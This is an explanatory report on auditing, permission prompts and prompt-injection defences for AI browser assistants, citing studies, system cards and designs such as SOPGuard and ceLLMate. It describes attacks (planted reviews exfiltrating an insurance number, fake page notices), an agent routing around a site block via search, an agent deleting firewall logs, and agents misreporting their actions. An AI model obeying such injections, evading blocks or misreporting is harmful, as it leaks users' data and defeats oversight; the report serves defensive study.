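| Fingerprint of the submitted answers | 8c1f… | Did the action match? |
| Action | Pressed "Submit" at 09:14:21, and the confirmation page loaded | What did the browser do? |
| Fingerprint of the previous entry | 51d0… | Has anyone changed the log? |

A fingerprint, which programmers call a hash, is a short code that software computes from a piece of data. Changing one character of the data changes the code. Here the two fingerprints of the answers match. If they differed, something would have altered the form after the patient approved it. The patient's browser can keep the readable list of answers separately. If that list contains "Tuesday" and produces the same fingerprint, the patient approved Tuesday.

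The form has a unique number because a label such as "tab 3" could refer to a different page an hour later. Cedar's guide gives a similar warning about user names. If an employee called Jane leaves and the company gives her user name to someone else, that person inherits Jane's access.

### Protecting the log

The last field in the entry makes tampering visible. The fingerprint of entry n covers both its own contents and the fingerprint of the entry before it:

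fingerprint(n) = hash(entry(n), fingerprint(n − 1))

Editing an old entry changes its fingerprint, which then no longer matches the copy stored in the next entry. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint or delete the most recent entries. To detect either change, the browser has to regularly send the latest fingerprint to a place the intruder can't change, such as an employer's server.

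The assistant must not be able to edit the log either. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's examples, a company gives an agent broad permission to write files so it can install updates. An insider asks the agent to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes the logs.

Logs can also have innocent gaps. Open Policy Agent discards events that exceed a rate limit set by the operator, and an operator can configure it not to log certain decisions. Numbering the entries in sequence reveals the gaps caused by rate limiting, provided the software assigns the numbers before it discards anything.

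A log that copied every answer would become a second medical record, and it might be easier to steal than the clinic's. Open Policy Agent can erase chosen fields before it uploads an entry, and it lists the erased fields so readers know what is missing. But if it erases a fact that a rule used, the decision can't be replayed. The clinic policy avoids this conflict because its rules check only whether the form matches the approved list and never use the patient's answers.

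Fingerprints can leak data too. There are only about 40,000 possible dates of birth in 110 years, so a computer can calculate the fingerprint of each one and look for a match. The browser should therefore mix a secret key into its fingerprints.

How long to keep a log depends on how long a mistake can go unnoticed. If a patient's appointment is six weeks away, a 30-day log may be deleted before the patient discovers the error. One compromise is to delete screenshots and readable answers early and keep the rest of the decision entry for longer.

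### How AgentWall performed

*AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) describes software that applies several of these ideas to agents running on a user's own computer. The software sits between an agent and its tools, compares each proposed action with a written policy, and then allows the action, denies it or asks the user. It writes the log itself, so the record doesn't depend on what the agent reports.

Aravind tested AgentWall with 14 cases and got the expected result in 13. AgentWall blocked attempts to read login keys, asked before deleting database records, and allowed ordinary reading and writing in the project folder. In one case, a script made 35 calls against a limit of 30, and the log showed 30 approvals followed by five denials, with the limit listed as the reason. Decisions took 0.198 milliseconds on average and 0.745 at most, which a user wouldn't notice.

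The failed case shows why policies need tests. AgentWall should have asked for approval before a temporary folder was deleted, but it blocked the deletion. A rule against deleting everything under "/", the top of the disk, matched any file path that began with "/", which includes every full path on the computer. This mistake erred on the side of caution, but the same flaw in an "allow" rule would have given access to the whole disk.

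AgentWall logged all 50 decisions in the session with the time, the tool or command, the answer, and whether the answer came from the policy or the rate limit. Aravind's list of logged fields doesn't include a policy version, which matters because AgentWall can load new rules mid-session, so two identical requests can get different answers. Aravind also calls the log "tamper-evident" in the paper's summary but describes no mechanism that would make it so.

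The test was small and used a script to submit the calls directly. It involved no AI model or attacker, and no person answered the prompts. The results show that fixed rules can run quickly and leave a record, but the test didn't measure how AgentWall would perform on a real task. AgentWall also can't log actions that bypass it.

### What browsers record, and who can read it

| Record | What it contains | Who can read it |
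|---|---|---|
| Chrome's work log | The agent's steps and its reasons for them | The user, in the tab |
| Chrome History | Pages the agent opened in the background, with a label | The user |
| Google's Gemini usage reports | Use of Gemini in Chrome, as part of overall Gemini use | The organisation's administrators |
| Edge's conversation history | Prompts, replies, a record of Copilot's work, and screenshots | The user |
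| OpenAI's compliance logs | Conversations, sign-ins, administrators' changes and use of Codex | Administrators of Enterprise and Edu workspaces |

Chrome gives the user the most immediate view. Berschadski says the agent writes its "exact logic" in the work log as it goes, so an employee can step in. The work log is still the model's own account, and Google's descriptions don't mention a log where an administrator could look up what the critic vetoed and why. The usage reports that Google (2025) announced when it launched Gemini in Chrome for businesses cover how much people use the assistant.

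Administrators have more control over Chrome's agent than information about its actions. Google's *Gemini in Chrome* lists settings that turn auto browse on or off and allow or block it on particular sites. According to the page, auto browse is not available to people whose employers manage their browsers. Berschadski's August article describes employees using it, so Google may have extended it to them since the page was written.

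Edge's screenshots are a good record of what Copilot did, but they don't show why Edge let it continue. Microsoft says that when the user takes control to type personal or payment details, Copilot stops taking screenshots and doesn't save what the user enters. But if the details are still visible when Copilot resumes, the next screenshot may capture them. Users can also delete the screenshots before Edge's 30-day limit. That suits a patient at home, but an employer couldn't rely on a record that the employee under investigation can erase.

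Microsoft says that workplace administrators choose the sites where Copilot can act, and that employees can look up the list. The organisation's rules against data leaks also apply, so Copilot can't summarise a page that those rules protect. Microsoft's *Configure browsing with Copilot* describes the feature as a preview for organisations outside the European Economic Area. Microsoft says the organisation's data policies govern how Edge stores page content, but does not say whether administrators can read Copilot's screenshots or individual approvals.

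OpenAI's logs come closest to a formal audit record. *New tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* announced them in December 2025 as files that nobody can alter, available within minutes. OpenAI keeps them for 30 days, so an organisation that needs them for longer has to download them. Employees can't hide a conversation from the logs by locking it with a PIN, according to the *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*. Personal accounts don't come with these logs.

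Since September 2026, the logs have also recorded administrators' changes to the policies for Codex, which include its browser controls. An investigator can find out who changed a rule and when. It's harder to work out which rule applied to a particular employee. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* explains that several policies can apply to one person, that the system reads them from top to bottom, and that one policy can make it skip all those below. An administrator can preview the result for a user before saving a change, but the preview doesn't show which policies applied in the past.

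The same page says an employee's approval of a site can last for one reply, one conversation or indefinitely, but cannot override an administrator's block. Administrators can also prevent employees from saving permanent approvals. OpenAI does not say whether the logs include each approval or each step in the browser, the entries an investigator would need most. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise* said that Atlas, the company's earlier browser, sent nothing to the compliance logs, even though its agent mode could act on websites.

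### Official guidance on records

Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026. According to TechInformed, it recommends that organisations record prompts, tool calls, memory use, internal reasoning, decisions and actions, as well as changes to an agent's identity or privileges. It also recommends comparing the agent's reports with independent system logs and holding any request to delete audit records until a person approves it.

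Recording all of that would also collect a lot of private data. The agencies also limit the problem by advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. A clinic that followed this advice would not let an agent handle its registration forms.

In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) separately advised organisations to log agents' actions and outcomes and to make the agents' decision-making visible. Both documents are non-binding recommendations.

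Australia's standard for agentic AI in government carries more weight. Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI* says the standard calls for auditable decision records and clear human accountability. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction* says agencies "must follow" a set of requirements but introduces the laws, policies and standards in that set as ones "to consider", so it's unclear how much of the standard is compulsory. The standard applies to Australian government agencies and does not require Google, Microsoft or OpenAI to give the clinic patient a decision log.

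## Do the limits match what users expect?

An assistant can surprise its user by going further than they expected or by stopping at a step they believed they had already authorised. Either could happen with each of the clinic patient's requests.

| Request | The assistant reaches further than expected | The assistant stops sooner than expected |
|---|---|---|
| "Summarise this page" | It sends a test result on the page to the model's provider | It leaves out the available appointments, which are in another company's frame |
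| "Fill in this form" | It submits the form, or adds a sister's phone number from an earlier chat | It stops at "Submit", or asks for an address that the browser has already saved |
| "Attach my insurance document" | It looks through the folder that holds the document | It opens a file picker and waits for the patient to find the document |

Stopping too soon seems the safer mistake, since patient users lose only a little time, but users who find limits tiresome may switch them off. In Claude Code, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking. These users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

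### Does "fill in this form" mean "submit it"?

A request to "register me as a new patient" includes submitting the form, because the clinic can't register anyone until it receives the form. "Fill in this form" is less clear. With a registration form, the patient may want to read the answers before the assistant submits them, but filling in a search box achieves nothing unless the assistant also presses "Search".

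A task may require actions that the user doesn't want the assistant to take without asking. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gives the example of someone who asks an agent to book a ride to the airport. The task requires spending money, but the person may still want to approve the fare.

There seems to be no study of whether people think filling in a form includes submitting it, so a designer has to reason from the costs. Suppose the assistant is right with probability q that the user wants the form submitted. Asking costs the user a, and an unwanted submission costs L. Submitting without asking makes sense only if:

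(1 − q) × L < a

If a question takes ten seconds to answer and an unwanted registration takes half an hour of phone calls to undo, the assistant would have to be more than 99.4% sure that the user wants the form sent before submitting it without asking. These figures are invented, but they show why the browser should ask before submitting the clinic's form even when the patient probably wants it sent. An unwanted search wastes less time than the question would, so the assistant should run the search without asking. The formula doesn't include the possibility that every extra question may make the user less attentive to the next.

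### What people think an assistant can see

In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people at a London university use Copilot in Edge to research a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. Most thought of Copilot as a search engine that summarised its results. People don't expect a search engine to read their other tabs, so users who think of Copilot this way have little reason to expect it to.

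The participants were largely unconcerned about what Microsoft did with their data, and none of them asked Copilot about it. They quickly gave it a lot of information because many believed that more detail produced better answers. One participant didn't realise that asking for halal restaurants could reveal their religion until the interviewer brought up privacy.

People interviewed for *PrivWeb* (2025), which studied agents that operate websites, were more worried. One felt that an agent could "crawl all information" in the browser, and others feared for their passwords. They were unsure what the agents did with their data and had not read the privacy policies. Neither study tested whether people knew which tabs, frames or files an assistant could read, so it is unknown how far their beliefs differ from the actual limits.

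Frequent use may not close that gap. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* covers a survey of 5,154 US adults in summer 2026. While 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works, respondents on average correctly judged only 48% of 12 statements about AI. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics, but the group's average score was 49%.

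Many professionals are also confident that they understand their agents. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood what their agents did, but 62.6% sometimes doubted that the agents were doing what they claimed.

### What people are willing to delegate

Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 98.1% were more likely to grant read-only access than other kinds. But 61.7% said they would never give an agent sensitive data, and 58.9% said the same about email and other personal information. A "read-only" permission could therefore mislead them, since it may cover sensitive data such as medical records.

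Being able to undo an action also matters to users. In a survey covered by Retail Dive, 42% of American millennials would let an agent spend up to $250 if they had a week to return the purchase. Without that option, the share fell to about a third. Across all generations, 35% of respondents wanted a person to review purchases first.

People can be more permissive in practice than such answers suggest. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. In the second group, a model allowed eight routine actions and left people to decide on the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones. People in the third group set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.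 The table gives the share of prompts that people approved for five of the unrequested actions. The last column includes only people whose rule was "ask".

| Unrequested action | Asked about everything | Model screened first | Own rule said "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
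| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People sometimes welcome actions that nobody requested, as most did with the call to the airport. The bank figures are more troubling, but the agent had no access to real accounts, and participants may have been less careful with a fictional person's money than with their own.

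### Why the same fact suits one form and not another

The patient might gladly tell the clinic about their asthma but be dismayed to find it in a job application. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains such reactions. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the norms of its setting, not on whether the facts are classed as public or private. Nissenbaum (2004) argues in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* that both collecting information and passing it on must suit the setting. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example of a medical setting, where it is appropriate to share one's physical condition but not one's salary.

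*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) lists five elements that describe a data flow: the type of data, its subject, its sender, its recipient and the transmission principle (the condition under which the data moves). *Understanding Privacy Norms through Web Forms* (2024) matches these elements to the parts of a form. For example, the website is the recipient, and the form's purpose implies the transmission principle.

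| Element | Clinic's registration form | Job application |
|---|---|---|
| Type of data | Asthma diagnosis | Asthma diagnosis |
| Subject | The patient | The patient |
| Sender | The patient, through the assistant | The patient, through the assistant |
| Recipient | The clinic | An employer |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for treatment | To decide whom to hire |

A browser that only labels a diagnosis "sensitive" would treat every form that requests it the same way. It also has to account for the recipient and the purpose. The person the information is about can also change within one form. When a clinic asks for an emergency contact, the patient is still the sender, but the phone number may belong to a sister who doesn't want it shared.

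Norms don't always determine which data a form needs. In *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants*, Ghalebikesabi, Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2024) asked eight people which kinds of data were necessary for 14 kinds of form. The researchers labelled 50 combinations of data and form as necessary, 460 as unnecessary and 232 as unsure. Where a law or another established rule applied, they used that instead, which reduced the unsure cases to 185.

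They then tested assistants on invented forms. One assistant decided for itself what to withhold, and another had a separate supervisor that reasoned about the elements of each flow. With Gemini Ultra, a Google model of the time, the first assistant filled in 21% of the boxes it should have left empty, and the second 1%. The second also completed 86% of the necessary boxes correctly, compared with 79% for the first. The test involved no attacker, and both models and attacks have changed since 2024.

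The supervisor could also answer "ask the user", which counted as correct when the label was "unsure". A browser could likewise ask only about disputed boxes. It would fill in the date of birth on the clinic's form, leave out the salary and ask about the sister.

*Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers apply the theory to language models, objects that surveys reveal people's preferences rather than norms. A majority may be comfortable with a flow of information that harms a few people. If most patients didn't mind a clinic passing their details to insurers, their comfort alone would not make it right for the patients an insurer might then refuse to cover.

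### Can a browser predict what the user would allow?

A browser that could predict what data a user would agree to share could ask for permission less often. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people to train an imaginary assistant by deciding what data it could share. They then built a system that predicts a person's choices from their earlier decisions and those of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time overall, and 94.4% of the time when it made only confident predictions. For people with no recorded decisions, accuracy was 66.9%.

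Filling in a form requires several correct predictions. If errors were independent, a system with 85.1% accuracy would get all nine answers on the clinic's form right 23% of the time (0.851⁹). With 94.4% accuracy, it would do so 60% of the time. Real errors probably cluster, because many people give the same answer throughout one area of life. In health and fitness, about half of the participants either allowed everything or refused everything. In shopping, finance and travel, between 32% and 44% did.

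*PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses these data, points out that people disagreed with one another and that the same person would share their location with one app but not another. These differences count against a single sharing rule for everyone, but not against a page-only default, since each user can widen it.

An accurate prediction of a user's choice can still be bad for the user. When participants believed that unnecessary data was necessary, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. Only 18.7% of participants made suitable choices for at least 90% of the data types. A system that learned from these choices would learn to overshare. The browser could safely use its predictions to decide when to be stricter, but not to grant access without asking.

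### What a high approval rate means

People were ignoring permission prompts long before AI agents. In 2012, Android phones showed a list of permissions before installing an app. *Android Permissions* found that 17% of users paid attention to the list, and that only 3% of 308 people surveyed online could answer three questions about what the permissions meant. Research on web browsers was more encouraging. A review in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) found that how well a warning worked depended strongly on its design. But people also stop noticing warnings they see repeatedly.

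The best figures on AI agents come from coding tools. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% that Salerno and colleagues cite. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes high approval rates to "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying close attention. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI do not appear to have published approval rates for their browser assistants.

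A rate of 97% doesn't prove that people are careless, because most requests may deserve approval. Suppose two people each receive 1,000 prompts, 30 of which they should refuse:

| Reviewer | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 30 of 30 | 0 of 970 | 97% |
| Inattentive | 4 of 30 | 26 of 970 | 97% |

To tell them apart, a researcher has to know which requests were harmful. Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and replace one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is much better evidence of inattention than the 97%. However, the testers had no projects of their own at stake, and Anthropic published the result to support replacing most prompts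 with an automatic check.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between their earlier and later reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The reviewers may have become less careful, or the code may have improved. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 33.6% of practitioners said they had become less careful about permission requests over time.

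### Asking at the right moments

In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), eight people supervised agents on tasks such as booking travel. Seven disliked confirming only at the end, but they didn't want to check every step either, and one said they would rather do the task themselves. In a later trial with 48 people, participants preferred checks partway through.

The paper calculates when those checks should come by weighing the time each one takes against the time needed to find and redo a mistake. If each step has a 95% chance of being right, the chance of getting ten in a row right is only about 60%, so a long task needs checks along the way. But the calculation assumes that the agent can redo a faulty step, and an agent can't take back a registration form once it has submitted it. The browser therefore has to ask before submitting, however reliable the earlier steps were.

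The most common error in the eight-person study was a mismatch between the agent's description of its actions and what it did. In one case, the agent's list gave 4 July as the chosen date, but the screen showed 9 July. A prompt about the clinic appointment should therefore take the date from the page, not from the assistant's description.

An automatic check can handle many of the remaining decisions. Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the tester experiment, although the company does not report how many harmless commands the check would have blocked. There is less evidence that people pay more attention to the prompts that are left. In Yan's study, screening cut the prompts from 18 to 10, but people approved slightly more of the unrequested actions. The sessions lasted about 11 minutes, which may be too short for fatigue to set in.

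### Permission for one use or for good

Lasting permission spares users the most prompts, but Microsoft calls Edge's "Allow once" the safest option and advises users to choose "Always allow" only for sites they trust. Given a similar choice, participants in Wu and colleagues' study chose differently depending on the tool. For a hospital-booking tool, they chose "always share" in 54.0% of cases and a single use in 33.9%. For a cloud drive that held travel documents such as passport scans, they chose "always" in 17.8% and a single use in 56.3%. Selecting the insurance document in a file picker fits this preference for single use well, because it grants access to one file for one task.

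Rules that users set in advance have done worse in tests than one might expect. Yan's participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. They then approved so many requests that the share of unrequested actions this group blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than in the group that judged every action. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Yan doesn't establish why, and added people to this group after random assignment had ended. The 16 "never" rules worked as intended, blocking 31 actions without a prompt.

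A browser might also offer lasting permission after the user has approved the same action several times. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a sign of a stable preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. Five quick approvals on the clinic's site are weak evidence that the patient wants the assistant to submit every future form there.

### Naming the data, the recipient and the consequence

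Better information in the prompt has the strongest experimental support. Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent builds a file from the full invoice records and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the file name look fine, so the user can spot the problem only if they know where the contents came from.

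| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action, such as the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

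Each addition was associated with fewer unsafe approvals, but the benefit of spelling out the consequence is uncertain. After adjustment, spelling it out lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point fall to a 3.8-point rise. Unsafe requests are also much rarer in ordinary use, so people would probably be less alert.

Even the best prompt let through about a quarter of the unsafe requests, and it took twice as long as the simplest one. Users can reasonably spend half a minute on one question before the assistant sends the clinic's form, but not on every box in it. That question might read: "Send nine answers to clinic.example? One of them, your sister's phone number, comes from an earlier chat."

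### Plans and warning labels

Claude in Chrome can ask users to approve a whole plan, which replaces many small questions with one larger one. People engage with plans. Anthropic says that Claude Code's users reject 39% of them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. But a developer may reject a plan just because they prefer another method, so the figure doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step. No comparable test has measured whether plan approval in browsers catches more harmful actions than separate prompts.

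There is even less evidence for warning labels. OpenAI puts its "Elevated Risk" label on a few features. In Codex, for example, the label appears beside the setting for internet access, with an explanation of what the setting changes, what risks it brings and when it is appropriate. OpenAI plans to remove the label from a feature once better protections make it safe enough for general use. Its announcement gives no data on whether people who see the label make different choices.

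The Android research gives some reason to doubt that a label would help, since Android's permission lists also described access in general terms before the user had a particular task in mind. A label looks the same whether the patient is using a real clinic's site or a fake one. OpenAI could test the label by showing it to only some users, then comparing how many in each group turn the feature on and what private data they let it use.

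## How much do enforced limits protect, and what do they cost?

Suppose a review on the clinic's site tells the assistant to send the patient's insurance number to a stranger. The model may ignore the review, because its developer trained it to resist prompt injection. If the model obeys, software outside it may still block the message. A rough formula shows where training and enforced limits each help:

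expected harm = number of attacks × share that succeed × damage from each success

Enforced limits mainly reduce the damage from a successful attack, while training reduces the share of attacks that succeed. An assistant that can read only one page and can't send data can leak little, even if an attacker deceives it.

### How often attacks succeed against recent models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, gives detailed figures for browser use. Anthropic built 110 test environments in which the model always came across a planted attack in a screenshot or the page's text. It ran each environment ten times, and software checked whether the attack worked. The models ran inside Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that can use a browser.

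Anthropic tested each model with and without auto mode, its strongest set of safeguards. Auto mode adds probes that scan what the assistant reads for planted instructions, and a classifier that blocks seemingly dangerous actions. Both checks are outside the main model.

| Model | Successful attempts, no added safeguards | Environments with at least one success, no added safeguards | Successful attempts with auto mode |
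|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% |

Cowork always runs the probes, so its users never get the version without them. Each row of figures also covers more than one model, because an older model took over when another safety classifier detected a cybersecurity or biology topic. Of the 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1, 21 came after such a switch. Anthropic checked the successful attacks and found that all of them occurred in low-severity scenarios. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a newer version on 9 November, so these results describe the previous one.

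With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 1,100 attempts. If the attempts were independent, they would rule out a true success rate above about 0.27% with 95% confidence. But ten runs of the same attack tend to have the same result. Counting each environment once leaves 110 observations, which can rule out only rates above about 2.7%. Both bounds apply only to attacks like the ones Anthropic tried.

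Test results depend heavily on the choice of attacks. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that Opus 5 had a 0% failure rate across 129 browser scenarios in an earlier test. In September, the same model failed in 2.09% of attempts without safeguards. A 0% result in one test may therefore not hold in another. The higher rate doesn't show that the model got worse, because the tests may have differed in their safeguards as well as their attacks.

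A coding test gives a cleaner comparison of results with and without probes. Gray Swan, a security company, runs an automated attacker called Shade, which improves its attacks through practice. On the same 40 scenarios, upgrading Shade raised its success rate against Opus 5 from 2.68% to 90.93% without probes, and from 0.39% to 18.21% with them. Anthropic considers the upgraded attacker unrealistically strong, because it practised on the test scenarios and got 200 attempts at each. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 handled itself led to a successful attack, although the older model that handled the rest often failed.

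For the browser test, Anthropic reused attacks it had developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, instead of using such an adaptive attacker on the newer models. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security".

How much training protects the patient also depends on which company's model the browser uses. Gray Swan's benchmark covers coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen. After 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 1.0% of cases against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant of the other companies' models. For most of the others, the rate was between 24% and 53%.

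A browser could instead use a separate detector to find hostile pages before the assistant reads them. Wang and colleagues tested five detectors on hostile pages that imitated sites such as Reddit and Google Forms, and on clean pages from the real sites. BrowseSafe missed between 41% and 64% of the hostile pages, depending on the site. WebSentinel missed at most 1% of them but flagged 44% of the clean Google Forms pages. If it flagged the clinic's form that often, the patient would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

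### What a 1% success rate adds up to

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 100, this comes to about 63%. Each attempt is an encounter with a hostile page, so visiting 100 ordinary pages does not carry a 63% risk.

Independence means that the result of one attempt tells you nothing about the next. Real tests don't behave that way:

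| Test | Success rate per attempt | Attempts | Predicted chance of at least one success | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, browser, no safeguards | 2.64% | 10 | 23% | 9.1% |

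The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat, a technology news site. In every row, the formula predicts more successful attacks than the researchers measured, because successes are concentrated in some scenarios while almost every attempt fails in others. Fable 5.1's 29 failures, for example, occurred in only ten environments. The 63% figure is therefore closer to a worst case than a forecast.

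Repeated failures in the same scenario also help attackers, because an attack that works once will probably work again. Zenity Labs notes that attackers can practise on their own accounts before approaching a target. Anthropic points out that one hostile email can go to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it.

At a 1% success rate, an email to 1,000 assistants compromises ten on average, whether or not the results are independent. If they are independent, the attacker will nearly always get around ten victims. If all 1,000 assistants respond alike, the attacker will usually get none, but one email in a hundred will compromise them all.

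An enforced limit doesn't weaken under repeated attacks. If the browser gives the assistant no way to send anything while it summarises the clinic's page, no number of hostile reviews can make it send out the insurance number. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, which makes such limits more valuable.

### CaMeL and the problem of reading web pages

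*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proposed CaMeL, an influential early design. According to *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025), CaMeL keeps trusted and untrusted material in separate contexts. The user's request determines which steps the agent takes and where data may go, so text planted in an email or document can't add a step. CaMeL builds on Willison's earlier proposal to use one model for planning and another for reading untrusted text.

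This works best when an agent uses tools with fixed meanings, such as "send email". On the clinic's website, the assistant has to look at the page, which also contains visitors' reviews, to find the boxes and buttons. If the browser can't separate the clinic's material from the reviews, the planner has to work without seeing the page.

Researchers have since adapted CaMeL for agents that operate computers. The planner writes out the whole plan in advance, including what to do if the page looks different from expected. An attacker can still alter the page so that the agent follows the wrong part of the plan. For example, suppose the plan is to book an appointment if one is available and otherwise to join the waiting list. A false "fully booked" notice would put the patient on the waiting list, although every step was in the plan. Three later designs instead check where data came from, what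 the browser sends or which parts of a page the assistant may read.

### Asking before data moves between sites

In their June study, Wang and colleagues found that browser assistants often copied private data from one site to another. They also built a defence, SOPGuard, which extends the same-origin policy to what the assistant types. When the assistant reads a page, SOPGuard labels the data with that page's origin. Before the assistant types, SOPGuard compares the labels on the text with the current page's origin. If any label differs, it pauses and prompts the user.

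Suppose the assistant reads a policy number on the insurer's site and starts to type it into the clinic's form. Because the number carries the insurer's label, the patient sees a question that names both sites. The patient sees no question if the assistant types only what it read on the clinic's site.

The labels also have to follow data that the assistant rewrites. If it adds up three bills from different sites, the total should carry all three labels:

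labels of new text = all the labels of the data used to produce it

SOPGuard prompts the model to identify which earlier data it used, because attaching the label of every site in the interaction history would interrupt the user constantly. A missing label can let a leak through, and an extra one can cause a false alarm. When the model's labels were compared with labels assigned by people, GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 both scored at least 0.955 with data from two to ten origins, where 1 is a perfect match.

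The researchers added SOPGuard to BrowserOS, the open-source assistant. Without it, BrowserOS running on GPT-5.4 copied private data in 3% to 100% of runs with hand-written attacks, depending on the pair of sites. With it, the rate was zero for those attacks and for stronger ones that a program had refined. SOPGuard also stopped the leaks that occurred without an attacker, when the assistant summarised a page containing another site's frame.

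SOPGuard barely affected ordinary tasks. Across four sets of tests, the largest fall in the average score was 0.8 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Tasks took between 2.07% and 5.79% longer, and the extra calls to the model cost money.

The zero leak rate isn't guaranteed, because SOPGuard relies on a model for part of its decision. When the researchers tried to make that model assign the wrong labels, hand-written attacks had almost no effect, but automated ones raised the leak rate slightly. The protection also depends on how the user answers SOPGuard's prompt. If its users did no better than the people who saw the most informative prompt in the study by Hossain and colleagues, about a quarter of the leaks it caught would still go ahead.

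### Checking what the browser sends

A click is hard to judge because the same movement can open a message or delete it. Meng and colleagues' Chrome extension, ceLLMate, checks HTTP requests instead of clicks. These are the messages a browser uses to fetch pages from a website and send it data. A request to cancel an appointment differs from a request to view one, even if the buttons look alike.

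Checking requests also blocks some workarounds. In an early experiment, the researchers blocked an agent from opening Hacker News directly, but it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result. A rule about requests to Hacker News would apply in both cases.

At the clinic, ceLLMate would work like this:

1. The clinic publishes a list of the requests its site accepts and what each one does. Meng and colleagues call this an agent sitemap.
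2. The clinic or another trusted party writes policies, such as "may submit a registration" or "may pay up to a stated amount".
3. When the patient gives the assistant a task, a model chooses the policies that fit and fills in details such as the amount.
4. The extension checks every request the assistant causes against those policies.

In tests, ceLLMate blocked the attacks in WASP, a collection in which planted instructions appear in places such as Reddit comments and issues on the coding site GitLab. Requests took 7.25% to 15% longer with it. In a separate test, leading models chose and filled in policies with more than 94% accuracy.

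That second result measures the choice of policy, not how many tasks the assistant completed. The policy could still be wrong on up to six tasks in every 100. The patient would notice a policy that was too strict, because it would stop them from registering, but one that was too broad might go unnoticed until an attacker exploited it.

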